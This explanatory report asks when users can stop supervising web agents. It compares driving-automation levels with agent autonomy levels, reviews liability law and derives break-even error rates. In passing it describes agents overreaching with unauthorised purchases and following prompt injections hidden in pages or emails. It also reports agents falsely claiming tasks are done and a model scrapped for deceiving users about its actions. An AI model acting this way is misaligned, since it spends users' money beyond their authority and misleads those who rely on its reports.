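# How reliable web agents must be before users can stop supervising them

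## What web agents do and what supervising them involves

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a task on websites for a user by reading pages and clicking, typing or calling online services. While a chatbot answers a question about flights to Lisbon with text, a web agent can open an airline's site, fill in the search form and buy a seat. *WARC-Bench* (2025), a web agent benchmark, defines a web agent as a program that takes a website and a goal, generates its own sequence of actions on a graphical interface to complete the goal, and stops when it has finished or judges the task infeasible. OpenAI released an early consumer web agent, Operator, in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it could fill out forms and order groceries using the same buttons, menus and text fields that people use, so website owners did not have to build anything special for it.

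Supervision means any work a person does to catch a web agent's errors, during the task or afterwards. Disengaging means stopping that work, either entirely or for one kind of task. Disengaging is attractive because people delegate tasks to save time, and supervision uses up the time saved. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, one participant said that following an agent too closely turns a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

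### Booking a flight, step by step

Suppose a user in Chicago types: "Get me to Portland next Friday, arriving before noon, for under $300."

The agent first has to turn this sentence into a goal. *A Survey of WebAgents* (2025) distinguishes explicit planning, in which the agent breaks the instruction into subtasks before it starts, from implicit planning, in which the model predicts the next action directly from the instruction and the current page. Only a written plan gives the user something to read before the agent acts. The agent can make its first error at this stage, because "Portland" could mean the city in Oregon or the one in Maine, and people disagree about which day "next Friday" is. An agent that chooses the wrong city can carry out every later step correctly and still fail the task.

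Next the agent opens a travel site and reads it. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on the security of AI browsers, describes two ways of doing this, which some agents combine. In one, the software around the language model extracts the page's elements from its underlying code or from the accessibility tree (the structured outline that browsers also supply to screen readers) and numbers them. In the other, the model works from a screenshot. With either method, the agent may miss something. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, a research web agent, to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, the agent never scrolled to the examples in the appetizer section, although the heading was visible on the screen. An agent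 booking a flight could likewise miss a cheaper fare further down the page.

Then the agent chooses an action. In *WARC-Bench*, the model receives four inputs at every step: the original goal, the current state of the page, the list of possible actions, and the history of its earlier observations and decisions. It then outputs one next action. An agent that reads text may output only "click [1582]", and the surrounding software then clicks element number 1582. An agent that works from images gives screen coordinates instead. A mistake here is a wrong click, such as selecting the 6 a.m. departure instead of the 8 a.m. one in the row below, or ticking a box for unwanted travel insurance.

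The site responds with a changed page, the agent reads it, and the cycle repeats through search results, seat map, passenger details and payment. Each cycle gives the agent a chance to notice a mistake and go back, but mistakes can also carry forward. If the agent enters the wrong date in the search form, the site returns results for that date, and nothing on the following pages looks broken. At the payment step the error becomes a wrong purchase, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for Operator's successor, gives as its main example of an agent's mistake.

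An agent can also overreach, which means taking an action beyond what the user requested or authorised, such as buying a ticket when the user wanted only a list of options. Google's help page for the agent in its Chrome browser, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, lists purchases without permission among the mistakes users should expect, along with wrong clicks and wrong quantities. Overreach can also result from a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

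Finally, the agent stops and tells the user what it has done, but this report may be false. Google warns that its agent may confirm that a task is done when it is not. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant asked for garlic puffs and fries with a pizza order. The agent's log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer.

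A silent error gives no outward sign, so the work looks finished and correct. A false report is a silent error, and so is choosing the wrong Portland. When a payment page fails to load, the user hears about the error.

### Forms of supervision

The most laborious way to supervise the booking is to watch it live. The user follows each page in the agent's browser, which takes as long as the task does. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the agent's slowness a major annoyance, and most wanted to leave it running and do something else. A user watching live can in principle stop every error in the walk-through before it does damage, including the wrong click that later steps would build on, but only by looking at the right moment and reacting in time. Live watching is also less useful when the agent calls a service in the background and there is no page to see.

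A user who approves actions can look away between approvals. The agent stops at certain points and shows an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse the next action. Each prompt interrupts the user and takes some seconds to read. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the user a plan before any consequential step, then asking again when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. The plan would reveal the wrong Portland, and the prompt before payment would reveal the wrong date if it displays the date and the user reads it. The user won't catch errors in steps that trigger no prompt. If the agent overlooked a cheaper flight, for example, the user will approve the more expensive one without knowing there was a choice.

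Being on call requires even less of the user. The agent works alone, and the user returns when it needs a password, an answer or a takeover, in which the user resumes control of the browser. The user must still stay reachable and accept interruptions at any time. Users could easily overrate this form of supervision, because an agent that often asks sensible questions looks careful.

It stops only the errors that the agent or some monitoring software detects. If the agent wrongly chooses Maine and doesn't detect the mistake, it has no reason to ask a person for help.

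A user who checks only the result does all the supervising after the agent finishes. Checking a flight booking may take a minute with the airline's confirmation email, which is better evidence than the agent's own report. Other results take far longer to check. When participants in the Magentic-UI study asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer, and a wrong sum is hard to tell from a right one without redoing it. Checking the result can reveal any error that left a trace, but it can't prevent errors, so its value depends on what the user can still undo.

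The last option is no supervision. It takes none of the user's time, but the user can't stop any mistakes, so the only protection is the agent's built-in safeguards and the airline's refund policy. Some people already come close to this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 40.2% of survey respondents reported letting agents run with little active monitoring. The respondents were software practitioners, though, and people buying plane tickets may not behave the same way.

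Users can combine these forms of supervision, and some of the work comes before the task begins. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers set limits in advance and planned with their agents, as well as monitoring them and reviewing the output. The $300 limit in the flight request, for example, takes a second to type and caps the loss without anyone watching, if the agent or the payment system enforces it.

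### Reversible actions and rare failures

An action is reversible if the user can restore the earlier state with little effort or expense. Searching, filtering and filling a cart are reversible, while sending an email or disclosing a passport number to the wrong site is not. Many actions fall in between, and some depend on the circumstances. Clicking "Buy" is reversible for a refundable fare but nearly irreversible for a basic one, so an agent has to interpret the fare rules to determine how reversible the purchase is.

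Most steps in the flight booking are reversible until payment, so one check just before payment covers most of the possible harm. An agent clearing out an email account permanently deletes messages throughout the task, so no single check can do the same. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* argues that designers should explicitly assign some form of oversight to money transfers, deletions, credential handling, permission changes and outgoing messages, though they do not all need the same kind.

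An agent's average success rate is a poor guide to its rare, severe failures. If two agents each try to book 1,000 flights, one might fail 50 times, always by stalling before payment and wasting ten minutes of the user's time, while the other fails 5 times, always by buying a nonrefundable $600 ticket to the wrong city. The second agent has the higher success rate, 99.5% against 95%, but its users lose $3,000, while the first agent's users lose a little over eight hours in total. An average can also understate an agent's reliability on high-stakes actions. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considered an underestimate, but in 100.0% of the cases that involved completing a financial transaction.

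### Consumer agents in late 2026

Several companies now offer agents that can do much of this booking. Google's auto browse finds and books travel, makes restaurant reservations and fills shopping carts. OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer (*ChatGPT agent*). OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists uses such as finding flights, preparing an appointment for approval and reconciling invoices. The company's newer assistants, called dots, keep working between conversations and can start without a specific request. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026), a dot notices a price cut on a television the user recently bought, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. A dot that starts without a request has no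 instruction to misread, but it has more room to do things the user didn't want.

The companies handle payment differently. Google's agent may hand the final transaction to the user. OpenAI's cloud browser asks for confirmation before it pays or books. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases, even in the mode that skips all approvals. Some sellers also restrict agents. In November 2026, United Airlines banned AI agents from making reservations for travelers, citing security risks and possible violations of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

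Companies advise closer supervision than their products are designed for. Google calls monitoring the most important protection and holds users responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases, yet its top plan allows up to 200 multi-step requests a day, more than anyone could sensibly watch. OpenAI lets a task continue after the user has turned off their phone, but the user must be available to sign in or confirm actions, and OpenAI recommends checking the result before relying on it. One version of Claude's side panel defaults to a mode in which automated checks review each action and the agent asks the user only when needed. Anthropic still advises users to "stay close" when money, important files or messages sent in their name are at stake.

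Users of these products already stop watching some of the time, by design, but they have no way to tell when that is justified. Engineers of automated cars have faced the same problem for longer, and they sort their systems into levels partly by who must watch the road. For web agents, the question is which tasks a person may stop supervising, at what error rate, and on what evidence. The tasks must be defined narrowly enough to separate finding a flight from paying for one. The error rate is the share of delegated tasks that end in a stated kind of error, since a stalled page and a ticket to the wrong city should be counted separately. The evidence must come from a source other than the agent's own account of its work.

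## Levels of supervision in automated driving and in web agents

Carmakers and regulators describe automated driving with six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The levels come from J3016, a standard from SAE International, a professional association of vehicle engineers. The standard's current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). The levels differ mainly in who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and reacts to what happens on it, and who is the fallback, the person or system that must bring the car to safety when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

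Most systems also have an operating domain, the stated conditions (roads, speeds, weather) for which the maker designed them.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | User, after an alert or an obvious fault | Limited |
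| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever people can drive |

The table condenses a fuller one in the previous edition of SAE International's *J3016* (2021). The short descriptions in the 2026 edition divide the work the same way.

### The duty to watch and the duty to respond

A Level 2 car can hold its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead, but it recognises only some of what happens on the road. The driver has to watch all the time to deal with the rest. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the driver's role at this level as "You drive, you monitor."

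At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its domain, including watching the road. One example in the 2021 edition is a feature that drives in congested motorway traffic. The person in the driver's seat doesn't have to supervise it but must stay ready to respond. If emergency crews send traffic off the motorway because of a crash, the car issues a "request to intervene" and the person takes over. The person must also react to obvious mechanical trouble, such as a broken suspension part, even without an alert.

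While a Level 3 system is working normally, it is responsible for detecting objects on the road. The blog Safe Autonomy (2021) calls it a common misconception that the driver should notice any it misses. Level 3 therefore demands a lot of the system, which must detect its own failures and approaching limits and warn the driver early enough for someone who was reading email to take control. If it misses a problem that the driver can't feel or hear, there is effectively no fallback.

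At Level 4, the system provides its own fallback. SAE International gives the example of a motorway feature that alerts the person shortly before the motorway ends. If the person is asleep and doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a safe stop. The person is a passenger with no duty to watch or respond, but only inside the operating domain. Level 5 removes the limits on the domain.

A higher level does not mean a more skilful machine. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a much harder task. SAE calls the levels "nominal rather than ordinal", meaning that they name kinds of system without ranking them. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people still rank them. It also cites a survey, from before the first Level 3 car reached the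 European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

The manufacturer assigns a system's level, which describes the role the person is meant to play, not how well the system performs. In SAE International's own example, a driver who ignores the road with Level 1 cruise control switched on is still the driver. SAE also states that J3016 is not a safety standard. Judging whether it is safe for a person to do only what the level requires takes evidence about the particular car.

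### Five roles for the user of an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is the best-developed counterpart to the driving levels for AI agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and it names each level after the user's role. Its running example is an agent that helps with a research report. The user's role changes from level to level, while the model, its tools and the request stay the same.

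As an *operator*, the user plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises an article when asked. As a *collaborator*, the user edits a plan the agent has drafted, keeps some of the tasks, such as forming hypotheses, and can take over the agent's tasks at any time. As a *consultant*, the user gives advice when the agent asks for it, while the agent plans and carries out the work. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take over.

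The agent contacts an *approver* only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs permission for a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a better case for these agents in closed test environments, or where human intervention would demonstrably make the result worse.

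Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult the user before every action, while a simple agent that can only call a calculator might run in the background all day without supervision. For web agents, this means that a better model is not enough reason to stop supervising, and that a developer can sometimes make it reasonable to stop by removing tools. But the claim is about what a developer can choose, and capability still determines which choices are sensible. For example, a company can release an agent at observer level even if it fails one task in five, but that would be a bad choice for its users.

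Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew it whenever the agent or its environment changed.

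Renewal would be awkward on the open web, which changes every day without the developer's involvement. The certificate would also confirm only that an approver-level agent stops to ask for approval, not that it asks about the right things, which is the user's main question.

Their proposed test, an "assisted evaluation", comes closer to an answer. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as observer level. Otherwise, a standby user helps, at first only by approving or refusing actions, then by giving advice, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The result is the least human help the agent needs to succeed that often, which is very nearly what a user who wants to disengage needs to know.

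This test is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy and capability are separate. An agent that never asks for help and usually fails is highly autonomous by their definition, but the test would give it a low level. A threshold for average success would also hide rare, expensive failures, such as the $600 ticket to the wrong city.

### Matching the two scales

The two scales match only roughly, although both run from a person doing nearly everything to a person doing nearly nothing.

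| Agent level | What the user does | Closest driving level | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and does most of the work | 1 | The agent acts only when asked, while a Level 1 feature acts continuously |
| Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over | 2 | The user may be busy with another part of the task instead of watching |
| Consultant | Gives direction and feedback | None | The user may have no way to take control |
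| Approver | Resolves problems and approves consequential actions | 3 | The agent can wait for an answer, while the car keeps moving |
| Observer | Reads the log and can shut the agent off | 4 or 5 | The level includes no requirement to stop safely |

The table does not show the most serious mismatch, which is in the approver row. The maker of a Level 3 car promises that the system will do all the monitoring and will ask for help in time. The approver level includes no such promise and only describes when the agent contacts the user. People supervising an approver-level agent may stop watching because the interface gives them nothing to watch. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably tell which actions need approval.

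The two scales also differ in what a system does when it meets an obstacle. When a Level 4 car cannot continue, it stops somewhere safe or gets help. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car meets unexpected roadworks and a remote assistant sends it a new path. An observer-level agent, as Feng and colleagues describe it, keeps trying until it gets past the obstacle or changes its approach to avoid it. This persistence is useful for gathering literature, but in a shop it could lead an agent to try the user's other credit card after the first is declined, or to buy a substitute for an item that is out of stock. Before people can let a web agent spend their money unsupervised, it needs to stop at such obstacles, as the car does.

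Neither scale has a level for users who don't watch the task but check the result afterwards, as OpenAI recommends for its cloud browser. A driving scale doesn't need one, because nobody can check a journey after it ends and then undo it.

SAE assigns levels to features, not whole vehicles, so the same car can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams. This practice transfers well to web agents, which could search for flights at observer level and pay for them at approver level. A single maximum level for the whole agent, as on an autonomy certificate, would either restrict searching needlessly or allow payments with too little supervision.

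### Where the driving analogy fails

Some of the differences favour web agents. A car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 300 metres in ten seconds, so a driver who responds late may be unable to prevent a crash. An agent on a payment page can usually wait for its user to return, although the price may rise or the flight may sell out in the meantime. This makes approval prompts practical. Users can also return some purchases afterwards.

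Stopping can do harm, however. Suppose an agent is moving a hotel booking to a different week. It cancels the old room and then finds that the hotel is full on the new dates. If it stops then, the user has no room. A car can usually pull over whatever it was doing, but an agent can stop safely only if it takes the steps in the right order.

Web agents also have a harder job because they must make many strategic decisions themselves, from vague instructions. J3016 excludes strategic decisions, such as where to go and when to travel, from the driving task. A Level 4 car that takes its passenger to Portland, Maine, instead of Portland, Oregon, has performed that task correctly if it was given the Maine address. In web agents, such decisions may cause a large part of the errors, and a reliability figure modelled on driving would not count them.

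Websites are also harder to survey in advance than streets. A company can confine its driverless cars to streets it has surveyed, which change slowly. But a retailer can redesign its checkout overnight or show different versions to different customers, so test results from last month may not apply to the page an agent sees today.

Some web pages are also designed to attack agents. Few people put up false road signs to misdirect cars, but anyone can publish a web page or send an email containing a prompt injection, and a successful one can make the attacker money. Attackers adapt, so an agent's error rate during a month with few attacks may be a poor guide to its error rate after someone discovers a trick that works on it.

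Finally, driving errors tend to be obvious at once. Level 3 depends on this, because the user is expected to react to an obvious fault even without an alert. A web agent's silent errors can go unnoticed for weeks, until a misspelled surname causes trouble at the airport or an unwanted free trial appears on a card statement. Because of these delays, a company that counts only the complaints from the first week will overestimate its agent's reliability.

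The driving levels are a good model for dividing up duties and naming a fallback, but a much weaker guide to how reliable a web agent has to be. Cars and web agents make different kinds of errors, and people have different amounts of time to correct them.

### An operating domain for a shopping agent

J3016 pairs each level with an operating domain, because "Level 4" means little without the roads and the weather. A claim that users can leave a shopping agent alone needs the same kind of detail. For a household that wants an agent to reorder supplies without supervision, the domain might look like this:

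| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Shops | Five named retailers that the household already uses |
| Goods | Items on a saved list, identified by product number |
| Spending | $60 per order and $150 per month |
| Terms | Free returns for at least 14 days, no subscriptions |
| Delivery and data | The saved address, no new personal details |
| Reasons to stop | Item unavailable, price up by more than 10%, unfamiliar checkout page, any request for new information |
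| Safe state | An unpaid cart and a message to the user |

The limits need enforcement. According to the 2021 edition of J3016, makers design Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor their own domain and to prevent operation outside it. For purchases, the firmest limits are set outside the AI model, where a misled model can't change them. FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* (2026), a consultancy's webinar notice, lists two tools for defining an agent's authority: intent mandates, which record what the user has authorised, and tokenised credentials, which stand in for the real card number. If the payment system rejects any order above $60, the limit holds even when a hostile page controls the agent.

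Some conditions are harder for software to check. Recognising an unfamiliar checkout page takes judgement, and the page may have fooled the agent that has to judge it.

This domain limits the money at stake to $150 a month even if every order is wrong, though returning the goods would still take time. It also makes errors less likely, because product numbers remove most of the vagueness from the goal and named shops keep the agent away from most hostile pages, at least if it ignores customer reviews and listings from outside sellers. Barriers around an airport shuttle similarly make errors less likely for a fairly simple vehicle. However, these limits make the agent less useful. "Find a birthday present for my sister" falls outside the domain, so users would have to supervise that task or do it themselves.

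### Who is responsible when nobody watches

Legal liability is another sign of when a person may stop supervising a machine, because someone who will be punished for its mistakes isn't really free to look away.

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government can authorise a vehicle that is able to do this safely and legally, and the authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances, which amount to an operating domain. The principles for judging safety must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

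Some authorised features require a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. Under section 47 of the Act, this person commits no offence, such as speeding, through the way the vehicle drives. The limits of this immunity closely follow the distinction between watching and responding. It ends if the car signals that the person must take over and the time allowed runs out. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or people who tamper with the car to use the feature outside its authorised conditions.

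A user-in-charge is therefore in much the same position as the user of a Level 3 car, except when the person fails to respond. SAE does not expect a Level 3 system to reach safety by itself in that situation, but the British government must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the vehicle deals with it safely.

Responsibility for the way the vehicle drives passes to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity". *Automated Vehicles Act: spotlight on liability*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that this could be the manufacturer. At roughly Level 3, the user is still responsible for responding to requests to take over. The user's immunity covers criminal offences, not who pays for the damage. It was not in force when the Act became law, and Shoosmiths notes that the government still has many detailed regulations to write.

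No comparable arrangement exists for web agents. In the United States, the consequences of a wrong purchase depend partly on how the agent paid. Suppose a user asks for shoes under $100 and the agent buys a $400 pair. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that a consumer who gave an agent payment credentials authorised the resulting transfer, even if the agent exceeded the consumer's intentions. The rules for credit cards arguably lead to the same result, because they recognise even apparent authority. But credit card users have more room to back out, because they can dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed.

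Other lawyers think banks may end up covering agents' mistakes without having planned to. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that federal rules on electronic transfers make banks responsible for certain errors, including "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones.

Chargeflow, a company that sells payment dispute services, writes that no law in the US, the EU or the UK determines whether a consumer who sends an agent shopping has authorised each purchase. It reports that Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, named liability among the open problems in a September 2026 speech, while the Federal Trade Commission has signalled that existing law applies. In May 2026 Chargebacks911 (2026), another dispute company, warned that Visa, Mastercard and American Express were launching programmes and pilots for agent payments while almost nobody had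 worked out how to handle the disputes. Both companies would profit from such worries, but the lawyers' disagreement suggests that the problem is real.

For now, an American who gives an agent a payment card is legally closer to a Level 2 driver than to a British user-in-charge. The product may let the user stop watching, but the user may well have to pay for what the agent does unsupervised. Google's terms for its Chrome agent likewise hold users responsible for unexpected purchases.

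Companies could change this without waiting for legislators. Money can make up for most of the harm from a wrong $60 order, though not for an injury on the road. If a company promised to refund every purchase outside the user's instructions and collect the unwanted goods, it could reasonably tell customers to stop watching at an error rate that nobody would accept in a car. Because the company would be paying for the errors, it would need to know that rate quite precisely.

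## How the cost of errors sets the reliability an agent needs

Users can stop supervising an agent when its costly errors are so rare that watching for them costs more than it saves. The break-even error rate is the rate at which the cost of supervision equals the losses it prevents.

### Deriving the break-even rate

The calculation uses six quantities, all for one delegated task.

| Symbol | Meaning |
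|---|---|
| *B* | Value of delegating, mainly the time saved |
| *p* | Error rate |
| *L* | Loss from an error that nobody catches |
| *d* | Catch rate, the share of errors the user notices in time |
| *r* | Cost of repairing a caught error |
| *c* | Cost of supervising |

Values are measured relative to doing the task by hand, which counts as zero. A user who delegates without supervision gains *B* on every task and loses *L* on a share *p* of them, so the average value per task is *B* − *pL*.

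A user who supervises loses *c* on every task. The user catches a share *d* of the errors and loses *r* repairing each one, and loses *L* on each error missed. The average value per task is *B* − *c* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *pdr*.

Subtracting the second value from the first leaves *c* − *pd*(*L* − *r*). Disengaging is better when this difference is positive, which happens when

*p* < *c* / (*d*(*L* − *r*))

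The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. *B* has dropped out, because the user gets the value of delegating either way.

Factories have long used a similar rule. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that the statistician W. Edwards Deming advised manufacturers to inspect either every incoming part or none. He recommended inspecting every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a defective one. This is the break-even formula with a catch rate of 100%.

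In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing every circuit would save money only if more than 1% were defective. Only 0.015% were. Each television contained 60 circuits, and testing them all wasted $17.76 per set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. Checking every transaction would save money if more than 0.05% contained mistakes, and 0.1% did, so the store should have checked them all.

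Two of Deming's conditions may not hold for web agents. He assumed that a final test finds every bad part before the product ships, but an agent's silent errors may surface weeks later. He also required a stable process, and told manufacturers to keep inspecting enough parts to know it was still stable. Websites and AI models change often, so a user who stops supervising an agent has the same reason to check a task occasionally.

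### Groceries, a flight and a bank transfer

Suppose a user's time is worth $20 an hour. Supervising the agent takes about six minutes, which costs $2, and delegating the task saves half an hour, worth $10. The user catches 40% of errors and repairs each for $1. The 40% is an assumption, though participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did overlook small but consequential errors in the agent's log.

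| Task | Loss from an uncaught error | Disengage below | Supervise between | Do it by hand above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery order | $30 | 17% | 17% and 43% | 43% |
| Flight | $600 | 0.83% | 0.83% and 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Bank transfer | $20,000 | 0.025% | 0.025% and 0.067% | 0.067% |

The same user can therefore stop watching an agent order groceries even if it gets one order in six wrong, but should keep watching it book flights until it gets fewer than one in 120 wrong, and make transfers until it gets fewer than one in 4,000 wrong.

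The last column shows the error rate at which the supervised value is zero. For the flight, delegating and watching is worth $8 before subtracting the cost of errors. Each error costs $360.40 on average, because the user still misses 60% of them. Dividing $8 by $360.40 gives an error rate of 2.2%.

Whether a user should book a flight by hand, watch the agent do it, or let it work unsupervised depends on how often the agent errs. If it errs on 3% of bookings, the user loses an average of $2.81 per booking when watching it and $8 when not watching, so booking by hand is better. At 1.5%, watching is best, gaining the user $2.59 per booking compared with $1 for not watching. At 0.5%, not watching is best, gaining $7 compared with $6.20 for watching.

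For the bank transfer, supervising the agent makes sense only within a very narrow range of reliability. If an agent gets one transfer in 1,000 wrong, even a user who is willing to watch it should make the transfer by hand, because they would miss too many of its errors.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), a paper on how people authorise agents, divides actions similarly. The agent acts alone inside an agreed "delegation envelope", asks at its boundary, and abstains or refers the matter to someone else outside it. Severe actions require more confidence than mild ones, but the definition doesn't specify how much more. In the break-even formula, the acceptable error rate is almost inversely proportional to the loss, so if an error causes ten times the loss, the agent must err about a tenth as often.

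The table leaves out the mistakes people make when they do the task themselves, such as mistyping an account number. If the user would get 0.05% of transfers wrong by hand, doing the task by hand is worth −$10 on average, and the limit for supervised delegation rises from 0.067% to 0.15%. The break-even rate for disengaging doesn't change, because it comes from comparing two ways of using the agent.

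Users also raise false alarms, stopping an agent that was doing the right thing. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a test for choosing between a person and a machine, based on the misses and false alarms of each. If the flight user wrongly stops 5% of correct bookings and loses $10 each time, supervision costs about $2.50 in total, and the break-even rate rises to about 1%.

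### What supervision really costs

The $2 is the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) makes the same point about reviewing AI work, where a programmer who rechecks reliable software has less attention left for fragile software. A user who runs several agents should therefore first stop watching the most reliable one, even if its errors alone would justify the time.

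Disengaging may not save the whole cost of supervising, however. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) studied posts by users of OpenClaw, an agent that people leave running unattended. It treats the work of supervising as part of delegating at all, rather than part of one particular method of oversight. If 80 cents of the $2 covers setting limits and wondering whether all is well, and the user still bears that cost after they stop watching, disengaging saves only $1.20. The break-even rate for the flight then falls to 0.5%.

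A better interface also makes it worthwhile to keep supervising a more reliable agent. In one experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a new display helped people find errors faster, with no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In the formula, that lowers *c* and leaves *d* unchanged. If a good display cut the cost of supervising a flight booking to 20 cents, the user should keep watching until the error rate fell below 0.083%. At that price, even rare errors are worth catching, though the agent is no more dangerous than before.

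### Not worth watching, but not safe to delegate

The catch rate is in the denominator, so a worse supervisor has a higher break-even rate. If the flight user is distracted and catches only 5% of errors, the break-even rate rises from 0.83% to 6.7%. If the agent errs on 5% of bookings, watching costs this user $2 and saves only about $1.50, so the user should stop watching.

The agent is far too unreliable to book flights unsupervised. Delegating saves the user $10 per booking, but unsupervised errors cost an average of $30 per booking, so the user would lose $20 each time and would do better to book the flight by hand.

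An error rate below the break-even rate shows that supervision isn't worth its cost, but not that the agent is safe to use unsupervised. Unsupervised delegation must also be worth more than doing the task by hand, which requires *p* < *B*/*L*, or about 1.7% for the flight. A user should stop supervising only when the error rate is below both limits.

Comparing the two limits also gives a minimum catch rate. Supervision can be the best choice at some error rate only if *d* is greater than *cL*/(*B*(*L* − *r*)). When the loss is much larger than the repair cost, this minimum is close to *c*/*B*. In these examples supervision takes a fifth of what delegation saves, so the user has to catch at least about a fifth of the errors. A user who catches fewer does better by either letting the agent run unsupervised or not using it.

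*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the same choice for workers who also decide how hard to check. In the model, extra checking effort finds more errors, but with diminishing returns. The best policy is always to do the work by hand, delegate and check, or delegate without checking. Workers who are weak at checking can end up delegating without checking because they would find too few errors to justify the effort, even if they are neither careless nor too trusting of the AI.

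Workers can switch abruptly between the three policies. A worker who gets slightly better at checking may go from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it and checking the results. This is because the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work delegated, so the best share is everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grew faster as workers delegated more, the switch became gradual, but the three policies remained. So the sudden jumps are less certain than the tendency of weak checkers to stop checking.

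They also applied the model to one clinician's diagnoses, apparently of chest X-rays, in 38 cases. The clinician was right in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right in 36.8%. Under the model, these results imply a catch rate of 9.3%, with checking taking 62% as long as an unaided diagnosis. By the rule above, checking would be worthwhile only if the catch rate were over 62%.

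That calculation is fragile because the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% of 38 cases is a single case. The clinician was also making a diagnosis with the AI's prediction available, rather than checking finished work. The calculation only illustrates how to fit the model to data, which is how Huang and colleagues present it.

### Rare, very large losses

In practice, the loss *L* is an average over errors of very different sizes, rather than the single known number used in the three examples. Suppose 99 out of 100 flight errors cost $100 each, for a change fee and some lost time, and the other costs $50,000 because the agent gave the user's passport and bank details to a fake airline. The average is $599, almost the same as in the table.

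A user who has seen 20 errors has an 82% chance of never having seen a large one. Without having seen one, the user would estimate the loss from an error at $100 and the break-even rate at 5%, which is six times too high. The estimate would be based on real errors, and seeing more of them would probably seem to confirm it.

Losses like these have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The Pareto distribution is a common model for them. In it, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest loss and a smaller α makes the tail heavier. The average loss is α*m*/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

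With a smallest loss of $30 and the same supervision as before, the results are:

| Tail | Median loss | Average loss | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | $42 | $60 | 8.5% |
| α = 1.1 | $56 | $330 | 1.5% |
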